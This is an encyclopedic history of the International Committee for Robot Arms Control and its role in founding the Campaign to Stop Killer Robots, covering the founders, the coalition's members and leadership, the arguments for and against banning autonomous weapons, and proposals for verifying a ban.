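# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

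## How ICRAC began and how the coalition was formed, 2009 to 2013

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, or ICRAC, is a small association of academics who want international limits on robotic weapons. Four scholars founded it in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. In October 2012 ICRAC and six other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. They launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013. The coalition is now called Stop Killer Robots and has more than 300 member organisations. ICRAC is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also works on these weapons.

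*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, dates the first efforts to regulate military AI globally to around 2009, when ICRAC was founded. Larger organisations took up the subject later.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. In their early texts, campaigners call it a "fully autonomous weapon" or a "killer robot". A tele-operated weapon also carries no crew, but a person at a distance decides on each attack. The Predator drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan worked this way.

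Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three categories by human involvement in their decisions. A human-in-the-loop weapon fires only on a human's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can pick a target and fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch counted out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with on-the-loop weapons whose operators supervise too little to make a difference.

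That last clause applies to real weapons such as the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operators had about half a second to overrule it. Even so, Human Rights Watch classed such defences as automatic, using a distinction from Noel Sharkey, one of ICRAC's founders. An automatic machine runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, while an autonomous one works in open surroundings and adjusts to what its sensors detect. Any treaty would have to draw this line somewhere, because the US Navy had carried a similar gun, the Phalanx, since 1980 and several other countries had comparable systems.

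Two duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, recur throughout the debate. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not attack when the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain, a test known as proportionality.

The coalition's founders were arguing about weapons that, as far as they knew, no army had yet fielded. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. By 2026 that had changed, and ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as "already a reality".

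### Sheffield, September 2009

The four founders had been reading one another's papers. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that the founders discovered a shared concern about military plans for armed uncrewed systems, especially autonomous ones. Such systems had appeared in American planning documents since the early 2000s, but governments had never discussed them with each other. The founders' meeting lasted two days, and one founder took part electronically.

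They came from different fields. Sharkey was a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who had been trying to interest the press since 2007. Jürgen Altmann was a physicist at Dortmund who had researched disarmament for some 25 years. *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry?* (2009), a blog post from the following month, lists the philosopher Peter Asaro at Rutgers University and Robert Sparrow at Monash University's Centre for Human Bioethics.

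Altmann's background helps explain why the new group's concerns were so broad. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, an interview given before ICRAC's first workshop, Altmann spoke of the civilians whom remote-controlled attacks were already killing in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. He also worried about dangers to arms control that exist whether a computer or a distant human gives the order to fire. An armed ground vehicle that met no treaty definition of a tank or armoured combat vehicle could escape the limits of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Uncrewed aircraft could be used to carry nuclear warheads, undermining the agreements that limited older carriers.

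In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) the four called on the international community to begin, urgently, a discussion about arms control for military robots. They put five matters on the agenda:

- the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict (a state that risks fewer soldiers, Altmann argued, may be readier to fight);
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, on the principle that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
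- limits on tele-operated systems, covering their range, the weapons they carry and their deployment in postures that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons;
- a prohibition on robot space weapons.

Only one of the five concerned autonomous weapons alone. The founders asked for a discussion rather than a treaty, and even that was slow to come. ICRAC's creation attracted the press, but Altmann reported few responses from governments. Sharkey later told fellow campaigners that the work had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

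### The Berlin workshop and its divided vote

To test its ideas on a larger group, ICRAC next invited most of the scholars who had written on the ethics, law or security of uncrewed military vehicles to a workshop, along with some military researchers and planners, the Red Cross, a few politicians and a few NGOs. They met in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010, according to *Arms Control for Robots* (2010), a page by the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, the German peace research foundation that helped to pay for the workshop. Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist, reported on the meeting while it was under way.

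ICRAC's own page, however, dates the participants' endorsement of the resulting Berlin Statement to October 2010. A New York Times article that ICRAC (2010) reproduced in part on 27 November also places the group's meeting "last month". The September date for the workshop is secure, since the founders give it too. October may be when the organisers finished gathering endorsements, or a mistake that the newspaper repeated.

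The statement passed by majority vote. ICRAC acknowledged that participants had disagreed about both the wording and the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy, and that some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed, including all four founders. The 2009 mission statement had been endorsed by all four of ICRAC's members at the time.

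In Berlin the signatories went from proposing topics to proposing rules. They wanted to prohibit autonomous robot weapons, robotic space weapons, and nuclear weapons on new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems. They proposed restricting the range, payload, and endurance of tele-operated weapons, and the number of each class that a state could field. They also wanted to restrict the development and acquisition of armed uncrewed systems below a minimum size.

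The signatories' central principle was that machines must not "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and that at least one person must answer for each such decision. They applied it to force that injures or incapacitates as well as force that kills, and to decisions to begin combat between units or start a war. They allowed exceptions where automation was long customary, or where there was a compelling case for using it to protect people from immediate threats. They had therefore already raised the problem of missile defences in 2010, but they left future negotiators to solve it.

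Sharkey told Gibson that the two classes of weapon should be regulated together because outsiders would soon be unable to tell them apart, as nobody would make clear whether a person was operating them. One of his examples was a South Korean sentry robot for the border with the North. Human Rights Watch later wrote that the robot fired only on a human command, but in the same passage cited an engineering journal's report that it had an automatic mode.

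### Seven organisations in New York

Asaro recalled in 2013 that ICRAC's founders had looked to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as their model and "knew we needed a bunch of NGOs", though they had only a sketchy idea of how such groups worked. The groups they had in mind practised what campaigners call humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to ban weapons because of the harm they do to civilians. These groups had helped to produce the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

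By 2011 some of these campaigners were taking up the subject on their own. In an April 2011 article, Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, called for a ban on fully autonomous attack robots. She had learned of them while writing about drones. In May the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in warfare. Richard Moyes, a veteran of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, had meanwhile approached ICRAC and raised its concerns with other NGOs.

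According to Altmann and colleagues, Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012 to discuss the status of autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, and the two began to work together. The next month Article 36, the British organisation where Moyes was a managing partner, called for an international ban on autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes this as the first such call by an NGO and as building on ICRAC's work. But ICRAC, also an NGO, had proposed a prohibition in 2009, so the claim is true only of established disarmament and advocacy groups. Article 36's April 2013 paper on British policy, *Killer Robots*, mentions that members of its staff belonged to ICRAC.

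The decisive meeting took place in New York on 19 October 2012, the month in which disarmament campaigners gathered there for a summit. Seven organisations agreed to form a coalition and to act as its steering committee, the group of members that governs it. They were:

- ICRAC;
- Article 36;
- Human Rights Watch;
- IKV Pax Christi, now called PAX;
- Mines Action Canada, an alliance of Canadian NGOs;
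- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams and five other laureates had founded in 2006;
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which work for the elimination of weapons of mass destruction.

This list appears in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*. The ICRAC founders' account leaves out Mines Action Canada, but this seems to be a lapse of memory, because the campaign's launch release also gives the number of organisations as seven. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief, a Japanese humanitarian group, soon joined the committee.

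### From the report to the launch

A month after the meeting, on 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The coalition already existed, but the report made its subject widely known. *Losing Humanity* argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a dangerous enemy, because doing so requires reading intentions. It also argued that proportionality calls for judgement in situations that no programmer can list beforehand. If a robot did kill unlawfully, courts would struggle to find anyone to punish, since the commander, programmer and manufacturer could each fairly deny having made the decision. The report proposed a pre-emptive ban, meaning a treaty prohibition that states agree before a weapon is in use.

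The argument from incapacity is the weaker part of the case, because better technology could overturn it. Article 36 warned against tying the case too closely to what robots can do. Altmann had conceded in his interview that if robots consistently outperformed humans, one could argue that the law of war required their use, though he thought this unlikely within one or two decades. Human Rights Watch soon softened its wording. In 2012 it wrote that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable" of meeting legal standards, but in a question-and-answer paper in October 2013 it wrote that there was "no certainty" they could reliably tell civilians from combatants (Human Rights Watch 2013).

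On 21 November 2012, two days after the report, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2013) called the first policy by any country on the subject. Article 36 objected that the directive did not permanently rule out such weapons.

The steering committee spent the winter preparing a public launch. On 22 April 2013, about 65 campaigners from 30 groups met in London to plan their work. The coalition launched the next day with a news conference and a friendly robot in Parliament Square. The press release, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), names all nine committee members and gives 19 October 2012 as the coalition's founding date.

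The coalition was founded at a meeting in New York in 2012 and launched in London in 2013. Some accounts of ICRAC's role as a co-founder count from the meeting and others from the launch. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* gives both dates.

### Leaving the drones out

At the launch, the nine organisations called only for a comprehensive and pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. This was the core of ICRAC's programme, but ICRAC had proposed it as a topic for discussion, and the coalition now demanded a treaty. The coalition left out ICRAC's proposed limits on tele-operated weapons and its separate proposals on nuclear arming and on space.

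The omission was deliberate. Drone campaigners attended the London conference, and the organisers knew the question was sensitive. Wareham, the campaign's first coordinator, wrote in the report that the coalition was "not enlarging the campaign's call to seek a ban on armed drones" and would take care over its language about them. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch drew the moral distinction at the conference, saying that drones serve objectionable purposes but a person still decides whom to strike.

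Goose's model was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had deployed such weapons. The ban was made under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. That precedent did not apply to drones, which were already being used in war. Sharkey put the number of countries with drone technology at 76.

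Some participants were concerned that if campaigners condemned only machines that act alone, they might seem to approve of machines that a human controls. Asaro, reporting from the workshop on ethics, answered that nobody was calling drones ethical and that people remained free to oppose them on other grounds. He added that a ban on autonomous systems would in time affect the debates over other weapons. Article 36 wanted the campaign to go further and say clearly that remotely operated weapons raised "separate but related" concerns that also needed attention.

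Even the narrower subject was hard to define. Moyes reported that his workshop readily agreed on the need for human control over attacks but then struggled to define control. A person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on, for example, exercises very little control. Discussions like this led to the standard of meaningful human control, which requires a person to have real and informed control over each attack.

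When the CCW's member states agreed in November 2013 to hold a first meeting on autonomous weapons, most of them wanted to exclude remote-controlled aircraft, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. ICRAC also described its own aims more narrowly. In *ICRAC Delivers Statement to States Parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons*, Bolton (2013) told the same gathering that ICRAC had urged states since 2009 to discuss prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. This was true but left out most of ICRAC's original agenda. After the first CCW meeting, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the first part of the mission was complete, but quoted only two of the mission's five points, those on the threshold of conflict and on autonomous systems.

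The founders themselves still supported the wider programme. In June 2013, two months after the launch, the four published a special issue of a journal on information ethics in which Altmann again argued for arms control of remotely piloted weapons.

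## Who did what in the coalition, at the launch and since

The coalition's own papers give the fullest account of how ICRAC and its partners divided the work. They include the launch release, a report on the conference held the day before, and annual reports covering 2020 to 2025. They are reliable on who held which post, who led which session and which organisations sat on the steering committee, but contain much less about influence. Workshop participants at the 2013 conference agreed not to attribute remarks to individuals, and the campaign supplies the steering committee's terms of reference only on request.

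Annual reports also tend to omit disputes. Poulson, who runs a non-profit that has belonged to the coalition, published material from the appeal against dismissal brought by the campaign's former government relations manager. The manager asked for an investigation into whether the campaign's working relationship with Austria had influenced the dismissal. This material presents one side of a contested case. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records only that the manager held the post until January 2024.

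### The spokespersons

For the launch in London the coalition offered journalists nine people to interview. The release, as published by Mines Action Canada, divides them into five principal spokespersons and four technical experts, and gives most of them a subject:

- Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative could explain why civil society groups were joining forces;
- Noel Sharkey of ICRAC could discuss the technology that the campaign wanted to prohibit, and its ethical implications;
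- Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch could argue that a ban was necessary and achievable, and explain American policy;
- Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36, could speak about British policy;
- Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the coalition's "initial coordinator", could describe the campaign and its plans.

The four technical experts were Jürgen Altmann and Peter Asaro of ICRAC; Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard; and Richard Moyes of Article 36. The organisers used the label loosely. They put Moyes forward to talk about British policy and Altmann, a physicist, to talk about German policy, and they assigned no subject to Asaro, a philosopher who had worked on neural networks and robot vision. Sharkey was the only one of the nine they expressly assigned to explain the machines.

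ICRAC supplied three of the nine spokespeople, as many as Human Rights Watch. Article 36 supplied two, the Nobel Women's Initiative one, and the other five committee members none. British reporters who wanted an interview had to contact Laura Boillot at Article 36, and foreign reporters had to contact Kate Castenson at Human Rights Watch, so neither press contact was from ICRAC.

Human Rights Watch also issued its own launch release, which quotes only Goose and names none of the other eight committee members. The release mentions the coalition's expertise "in robotics and science" but does not identify its source.

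### The conference of 22 April 2013

The day before the launch, campaigners spent the morning discussing why a ban was needed and the afternoon on how to get one. Williams, Sharkey and Goose gave the opening talks, and Sharkey explained what fully autonomous weapons were. Two people led each workshop, according to the agenda in Wareham's report.

| Session | Workshop | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Technical questions | Sharkey (ICRAC), Moyes (Article 36) |
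| Morning | Legal concerns | Docherty (Human Rights Watch), Kenny Pyetranker (Harvard clinic) |
| Morning | Moral and ethical considerations | Asaro (ICRAC), Miriam Struyk (IKV Pax Christi) |
| Morning | Opposition to the ban | Goose (Human Rights Watch), Nash (Article 36) |
| Afternoon | National campaigning | Paul Hannon (Mines Action Canada), Boillot (Article 36) |
| Afternoon | International outreach | Nash (Article 36), Docherty (Human Rights Watch) |
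| Afternoon | Messaging and communications | Wareham (Human Rights Watch), Struyk (IKV Pax Christi) |
| Afternoon | Research needs | Moyes (Article 36), Goose (Human Rights Watch) |

ICRAC's members co-led two of the four morning workshops and none of the four afternoon ones. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 each helped lead five of the eight. It looks as though the academics supplied the reasons for a ban and the professional campaigners planned how to achieve it.

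The division was less neat than the agenda suggests. Sharkey shared the technical workshop with Moyes, who reported its results to the full meeting. The workshop on research needs fits the division even less well, because two campaigners ran it when scholars might have been expected to. Its participants listed questions close to ICRAC's own work, such as what killer robots would be unable to do and how inspectors could verify a ban, a problem in Altmann's field. But Moyes explained the need for research in campaigners' terms, saying it would build credibility with governments and help to rebut opponents, and he thought that quantity mattered as well as quality. The agenda also doesn't show who spoke most, and ICRAC's members were free to join the afternoon discussions because participants chose their own workshops.

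The list of participants has nine names under ICRAC, more than under any other group, and five of the nine were from Leeds Metropolitan University. But ICRAC did not organise the event. In closing the conference, Goose credited most of that work to Boillot, Castenson and Wareham, who had conceived the event.

The two documents differ on attendance. The launch release gives 60 representatives from 33 NGOs in ten countries, while Wareham's report, dated four months later, gives 65 from 30 groups. The report's own list contains 58 names, some from bodies marked as observers rather than NGOs. These differences don't change who led what, but the coalition's figures for its early events are clearly approximate.

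### What the partners brought

Human Rights Watch provided the campaign's coordinator and experienced staff. Wareham had worked on both the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Goose chaired the international coalition that campaigned for them. Human Rights Watch had also helped secure the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and a 2003 agreement on explosives left behind after wars. Docherty, who wrote *Losing Humanity* while teaching at Harvard's clinic, did most of the organization's legal research.

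Human Rights Watch has continued that legal work since its time as coordinator ended. At a consultation of the CCW's expert group in January 2026, its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) supported the campaign's position and added points of its own, recommending that the word "lethal" be dropped from the description of the weapons and warning that the term "identify" might narrow the range of systems covered.

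Article 36 was much smaller, but its leaders had run campaigns of this kind before. Nash had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 to 2011, and Moyes had co-chaired it. They were also good at turning moral objections into demands that diplomats could negotiate over. Reporting back from the workshop on opponents, Nash proposed to answer awkward questions about defensive systems by requiring "meaningful, accountable human control over every individual attack" and leaving governments to show how they would ensure it. He also argued that if Britain really had no plans to build such weapons, it should want to help set a standard against them early.

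Williams brought the coalition a famous name and the precedent of the landmine campaign. Twenty years earlier, also in London, she had attended that campaign's first NGO conference, at a time when people called its aim utopian. In 2014 she and 20 other Nobel peace laureates jointly called for a ban, according to *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots' own chronology.

Mines Action Canada and IKV Pax Christi knew how to campaign within a single country. Hannon, who headed the Canadian alliance, reported that national campaigners wanted simple demands, visual material and more information about the threat. The Dutch group later took on work that might have seemed better suited to ICRAC. In December 2020 it collected signatures from 170 Dutch scientists for an open letter, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022).

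In 2013 the committee also included Pugwash, which had long worked on science and world affairs, so ICRAC was not the only member with a scientific background. But Pugwash provided no spokesperson and led no workshop.

The coalition's records also differ on where the story begins. Wareham, in *Passing the Baton*, starts in October 2012, when Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence, and recalls setting up the campaign "from scratch". The chronology on the campaign's website starts five years earlier with a newspaper article by Sharkey, and includes both ICRAC's founding and its Berlin workshop. The accounts are compatible, because Wareham is describing the history of the organisation, while the chronology covers the issue as a whole. The chronology also records that in 2008, the year before ICRAC was founded, the British group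 Landmine Action supported a treaty against machines that make their own targeting decisions. Moyes had been the group's policy director, though the chronology does not connect him with its support for the treaty. The 2008 entry also undercuts Article 36's claim that it was the first NGO to make such a call, in 2012.

### From Human Rights Watch to an office in Geneva

Human Rights Watch remained the coordinator for more than eight years. Wareham stepped down in March 2021. Human Rights Watch's staff profile, *Mary Wareham*, confirms the date. The pandemic had hastened her long-planned return from the United States to New Zealand. She stayed at Human Rights Watch, which kept its seat on the steering committee.

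Moyes took over as coordinator, and Article 36 began guiding the campaign. The campaign had hired its first full-time employee only in June 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*. Under Moyes, its managers for outreach, government relations and media took on more of the leadership and spoke for the campaign themselves. Moyes left the post in January 2024, and steering committee members supported the staff for the following year. In January 2025 Nicole van Rooijen joined from the International Committee of the Red Cross as executive director. ICRAC shared in the committee's oversight of the campaign throughout, but never provided the coordinator.

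The campaign was not a legal entity, so Mines Action Canada acted as its legal and financial sponsor, while Human Rights Watch sponsored its charitable giving programme. ICRAC did not handle the campaign's money. Most of the income came from private donors through a foundation in Geneva. In the year to March 2021, foundations provided about $1.13 million of the campaign's $1.16 million income.

The campaign has since become an independent Swiss association. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* dates its incorporation to 2023, although the campaign's 2023 report described it as not independently registered. The discrepancy had little practical effect, because the association had no staff, funds or activities until August 2025.

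Thirteen of the groups at the London conference had already joined the coalition. It had 174 member organisations by March 2021, 253 by March 2024, and 301 in 76 countries by the end of 2025.

### The steering committee, then and now

The committee had nine members at the launch and nine at the end of 2025, but only five organisations appear on both lists.

| Organisation | April 2013 | End of 2025 | Change |
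|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Yes | Yes | |
| ICRAC | Yes | Yes | |
| Article 36 | Yes | Yes | |
| Mines Action Canada | Yes | Yes | |
| PAX (formerly IKV Pax Christi) | Yes | Yes | |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | Yes | No | Left in December 2020 |
| Pugwash Conferences | Yes | No | Left between 2021 and 2024 |
| Association for Aid and Relief, Japan | Yes | No | Left in 2024 or early 2025 |
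| Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | Yes | No | Left in 2024 or early 2025 |
| Amnesty International | No | Yes | Joined by March 2021 |
| SEHLAC, a Latin American and Caribbean network | No | Yes | Joined by March 2021 |
| Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, Nigeria | No | Yes | Joined in 2024 or early 2025 |
| Protection, based in Egypt and France | No | Yes | Joined in 2024 or early 2025 |

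All five were among the seven organisations that had agreed to form the coalition in October 2012. Pugwash left the committee, but Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* still listed it as a member of the campaign in January 2025. Its departure left ICRAC as the only association of scholars on the committee.

In 2026 the campaign's committee grew to twelve members. By October, Stop Killer Robots had added Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International to its list, which still included ICRAC.

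The word "founder" needs some care in these records. The annual report for 2020 describes all ten organisations then on the committee as founding members, but Amnesty International and SEHLAC were not on it at the launch. At the London conference, Amnesty's Brian Wood thanked the people who had persuaded Amnesty to join and said that it still needed to explain these weapons to its own movement. ICRAC's claim to be a founder is much stronger because it rests on documents from 2013.

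### A wider mandate

At the launch the coalition wanted a pre-emptive ban on one class of weapon. It now seeks a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and its work extends beyond war. Participants in the 2013 legal workshop had already wanted to cover law enforcement too. In November 2020 the campaign adopted a statement of aims that included policing and border control. The statement also opposed "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's term for reducing people to data that machines then use to make decisions about them.

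In 2025 the campaign made its largest change, extending its mandate to AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, meaning software that helps people decide, for example by suggesting whom to attack. Van Rooijen explained that autonomous weapons stood at the end of a "pipeline of harm", which began when someone collected personal data without informed consent. A treaty on autonomous weapons remained the campaign's main objective.

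The campaign's new work on data and software goes beyond the limit its founders set to exclude drones, because it covers cases where a person may still approve a target that software has suggested. It does not revive ICRAC's original programme, because ICRAC's proposed limits on tele-operated weapons applied to the machines themselves.

### ICRAC's place in the campaign today

The campaign no longer depends on ICRAC for expertise as it did in 2013. It built a research team, Automated Decision Research, which tracks government positions and weapons with autonomous features. By March 2025 the team's monitor covered all 193 UN member states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The team's researchers have also briefed diplomats and given press interviews. ICRAC's founders did some of this work at the launch. The campaign's staff list of October 2026 includes none of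 the team's researchers, so it is unclear how much of the team remains.

ICRAC has meanwhile gained a more senior position in the campaign through Asaro. Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) introduced him as vice-chair of ICRAC and a spokesperson for the campaign. By 2024 he was vice-chair of the campaign, with Maria Pia Devoto as chair, and the campaign chose him to accept an Italian peace prize in Rome that October. By 2025 he also chaired ICRAC, with Sharkey as emeritus chair. He and Elke Schwarz, one of ICRAC's vice-chairs, acted as its liaisons with the campaign. Schwarz had attended the 2013 conference as an academic guest.

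Because Asaro holds both offices, he has a say in the campaign's leadership that ICRAC lacked when Human Rights Watch ran the campaign. His dual role also makes ICRAC's contribution harder to isolate, because he often appears under the campaign's name alone. In Technology Pill's podcast *War Machines feat Stop Killer Robots and PAX* (April 2026), he was billed as a representative of Stop Killer Robots. The subjects included the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which falls under the campaign's wider mandate. By contrast, ICRAC and the campaign had separate speakers on a panel at a UN meeting in New York in October 2025.

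The annual report for 2025 still lists Asaro as vice-chair. The campaign's October 2026 list of committee members names organisations but no officers, so it does not show whether he still holds the post.

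## What ICRAC supplied as the academic and technical voice

ICRAC's contribution is easiest to separate from the campaign's in its own speeches, papers and statements to diplomats. In these, ICRAC predicted what robots would be unable to do and made moral arguments that would hold even if those predictions were wrong. Its members also tried to work out how to enforce a ban, a problem the coalition's other founders mostly left for later.

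### Sharkey's six reasons

Sharkey gave campaigners six reasons for concern at the London conference in April 2013, which Wareham recorded in the conference report.

| Concern | Sharkey's argument | Could better technology weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Robots lack the judgement to tell a soldier from a civilian | Yes |
| Proportionality | Weighing civilian deaths against military gain takes a commander's experience and common sense | Yes, in the form Sharkey gave it |
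| Accountability | Nobody can hold a robot responsible, and it is unclear whether to blame its manufacturer, its programmer or the firm that made its sensors | Hardly |
| Easier resort to war | "Bloodless" wars appeal to high-tech countries but may not be bloodless for civilians | No |
| Proliferation | Money will drive an arms race, and the weapons will eventually come back to harm their makers | No |
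| Swarms | Nobody knows how secret combat programs will behave when they meet, and they could start a conflict by accident | Only partly |

The arguments about distinction and proportionality have the closest connection to existing law, but they are also the most exposed to technical progress.

The swarm argument is stronger than it looks, because an army can test its own program for years but cannot test it against an enemy program it has never seen. Better engineering on both sides would not solve this problem.

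Better technology would not remove the worries that autonomous weapons will make war easier and will proliferate, and a reliable weapon may be more tempting to use than an unreliable one. But both worries also apply to remotely flown drones, which keep soldiers out of danger and were already spreading. These two reasons fit ICRAC's original programme, which included limits on tele-operated weapons, better than the narrower ban that the campaign called for at its launch the next day.

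On accountability, Sharkey added that commanders had told him they did not want such weapons because they would have to answer for them. This slightly undercuts his point, because commanders who expect the blame may in fact be legally accountable, although punishing them for something they could not foresee might be unfair.

### Arkin's objection

When critics claim that robots cannot do something, others can reply that robots may learn to do it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had worked with the Pentagon, was the best-known scholar to make that case. He thought robots might behave better than soldiers, though he did not expect them to be perfect.

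Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, and under stress they see what they expect to see. A robot has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire until its target was confirmed, even if it was destroyed as a result. It could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, and it could report crimes by the troops around it. If such machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in their place, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Arkin himself favoured a moratorium, which would leave time to find out whether they did.

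Participants in London discussed this objection in several workshops without naming Arkin. Nash, reporting from the workshop on opponents, summarized it as the argument that there might be a "moral obligation" to use weapons that proved better at protecting civilians. He admitted that the group had not always found a "slam-dunk" answer to its opponents.

Docherty's legal workshop argued from precaution that states should not wait to find out whether the technology works. That is reasonable for a weapon nobody has built, but less persuasive if the alternative is soldiers with a known record of abuses. Asaro suggested that even if some robots protected civilians, dangerous ones were much more likely to spread. This is a better practical argument, since an army that can program robots to show restraint can also choose not to.

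Many of the benefits Arkin described also do not require a robot to make the decision. A drone operator far from the battlefield is in no physical danger and so can wait, and software could block an unlawful shot that a person had ordered. These replies do not refute Arkin's conditional claim, but they cast doubt on whether armies would ever meet its conditions or would need autonomous weapons to get the same results.

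### Asaro's argument from rights

Asaro therefore told the London conference that campaigners should rest their case on human rights, which he considered a stronger argument than a count of likely deaths. He said the wrong lay in letting a system decide, without human judgement, whether to revoke someone's right to life. On this view, the case for a ban does not depend on how well the robot performs. Asaro thought the argument also covered machines that arrest people or use tear gas on them. He found it harder to apply to defences against incoming missiles, because they do not aim at people.

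Asaro also had an argument meant for soldiers. Officers regard their work as a profession that demands virtue, and he thought many would dislike the idea of a computer replacing them.

Asaro gave a much fuller version in May 2025, when he spoke for ICRAC at UN consultations in New York. He argued that proportionality requires someone to compare things that have no natural numerical value, such as a bridge's worth to an army and its worth to the families who depend on it. Any numbers a programmer assigns to them are arbitrary. Training an algorithm to learn the values from data is worse, in his view, because then nobody has taken responsibility for them. He concluded that an algorithm's decision to kill is always arbitrary, however accurate the weapon.

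This changes Sharkey's point about proportionality from a technical claim into a moral one, which better sensors cannot answer. But Asaro reached the conclusion "by definition", which leaves it open to challenge. A supporter of Arkin could ask why a civilian should accept a higher risk of death so that a human being makes the mistake. Asaro's answer was that killing without moral judgement damages everyone's dignity as well as the victim's. This is unlikely to persuade readers who care mainly about the number of deaths, and no experiment could settle the matter.

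Asaro also distinguished between attacking a tank, knowing that the people inside may die, and designing a machine to target people. In the second case, he said, the designers have authorised the killing in advance. The distinction matters politically because it allowed ICRAC to support a more limited treaty than the one it had sought in 2013. Asaro followed a two-tier approach proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which some weapons could still select military vehicles and installations by themselves, subject to regulation and human supervision. He ruled out automated attacks on people and on civilian objects, even objects that an enemy was using for military purposes.

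### The scientists' call

ICRAC also gathered support from other experts. At the London conference, Wareham reported that Sharkey and ICRAC were coordinating a statement by scientists. She listed it among the activities planned for the coming months, when the campaign hoped to announce something new at least every month.

ICRAC published the result on 16 October 2013, a month before the CCW's member states decided whether to take up the subject. More than 270 people in 37 countries had signed it, all of them specialists in computing, engineering, robotics, AI or a related field.

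The signatories called for a ban on developing and deploying autonomous weapons, "given the limitations and unknown future risks" of the technology, and wrote that "decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines". The call combined a technical reason with a moral principle, much as Sharkey and Asaro had done between them in London. Altmann later quoted both parts to diplomats in Geneva, according to ICRAC (2014).

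The list showed governments that some people who understood the technology wanted to prohibit its use in weapons. That made it harder to dismiss the campaigners as outsiders frightened by science fiction. The list could not show what most experts thought, because ICRAC was collecting supporters, not surveying a profession. Nash's workshop had described people in science and technology as split on the question. The signatories' expertise also carried more authority on the technology's limits than on the moral principle, where a roboticist has no more authority than anyone else.

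### How to check a ban

Nash's workshop discussed another practical objection from opponents, that a country could install the software for autonomous attacks at the last minute and nobody could tell beforehand. Nash replied that ways of checking would exist and that other treaties offered many models, but he did not describe one.

On 31 May 2013, ICRAC published *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann. ICRAC described it as a first conceptual sketch of technical measures to verify human control.

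Their problem was that inspecting a weapon cannot prove it will never attack on its own. Two drones may have the same airframe, camera and missiles, while a small difference in software allows one of them to fire without permission. Even an inspector who reads all the code learns only what is installed that day. Gubrud and Altmann therefore moved the main check to the period after an attack. The scheme works roughly as follows:

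1. A named person controls each attack and answers for it.
2. The weapon system records its sensor data, its communications with the operator, and what the operator did.
3. The state secures the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
4. If another state or a treaty body questions the attack, investigators examine the record to see whether a person ordered it.

For the third step, a state could calculate a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It could deposit the code with an international body immediately and keep the secret record at home.

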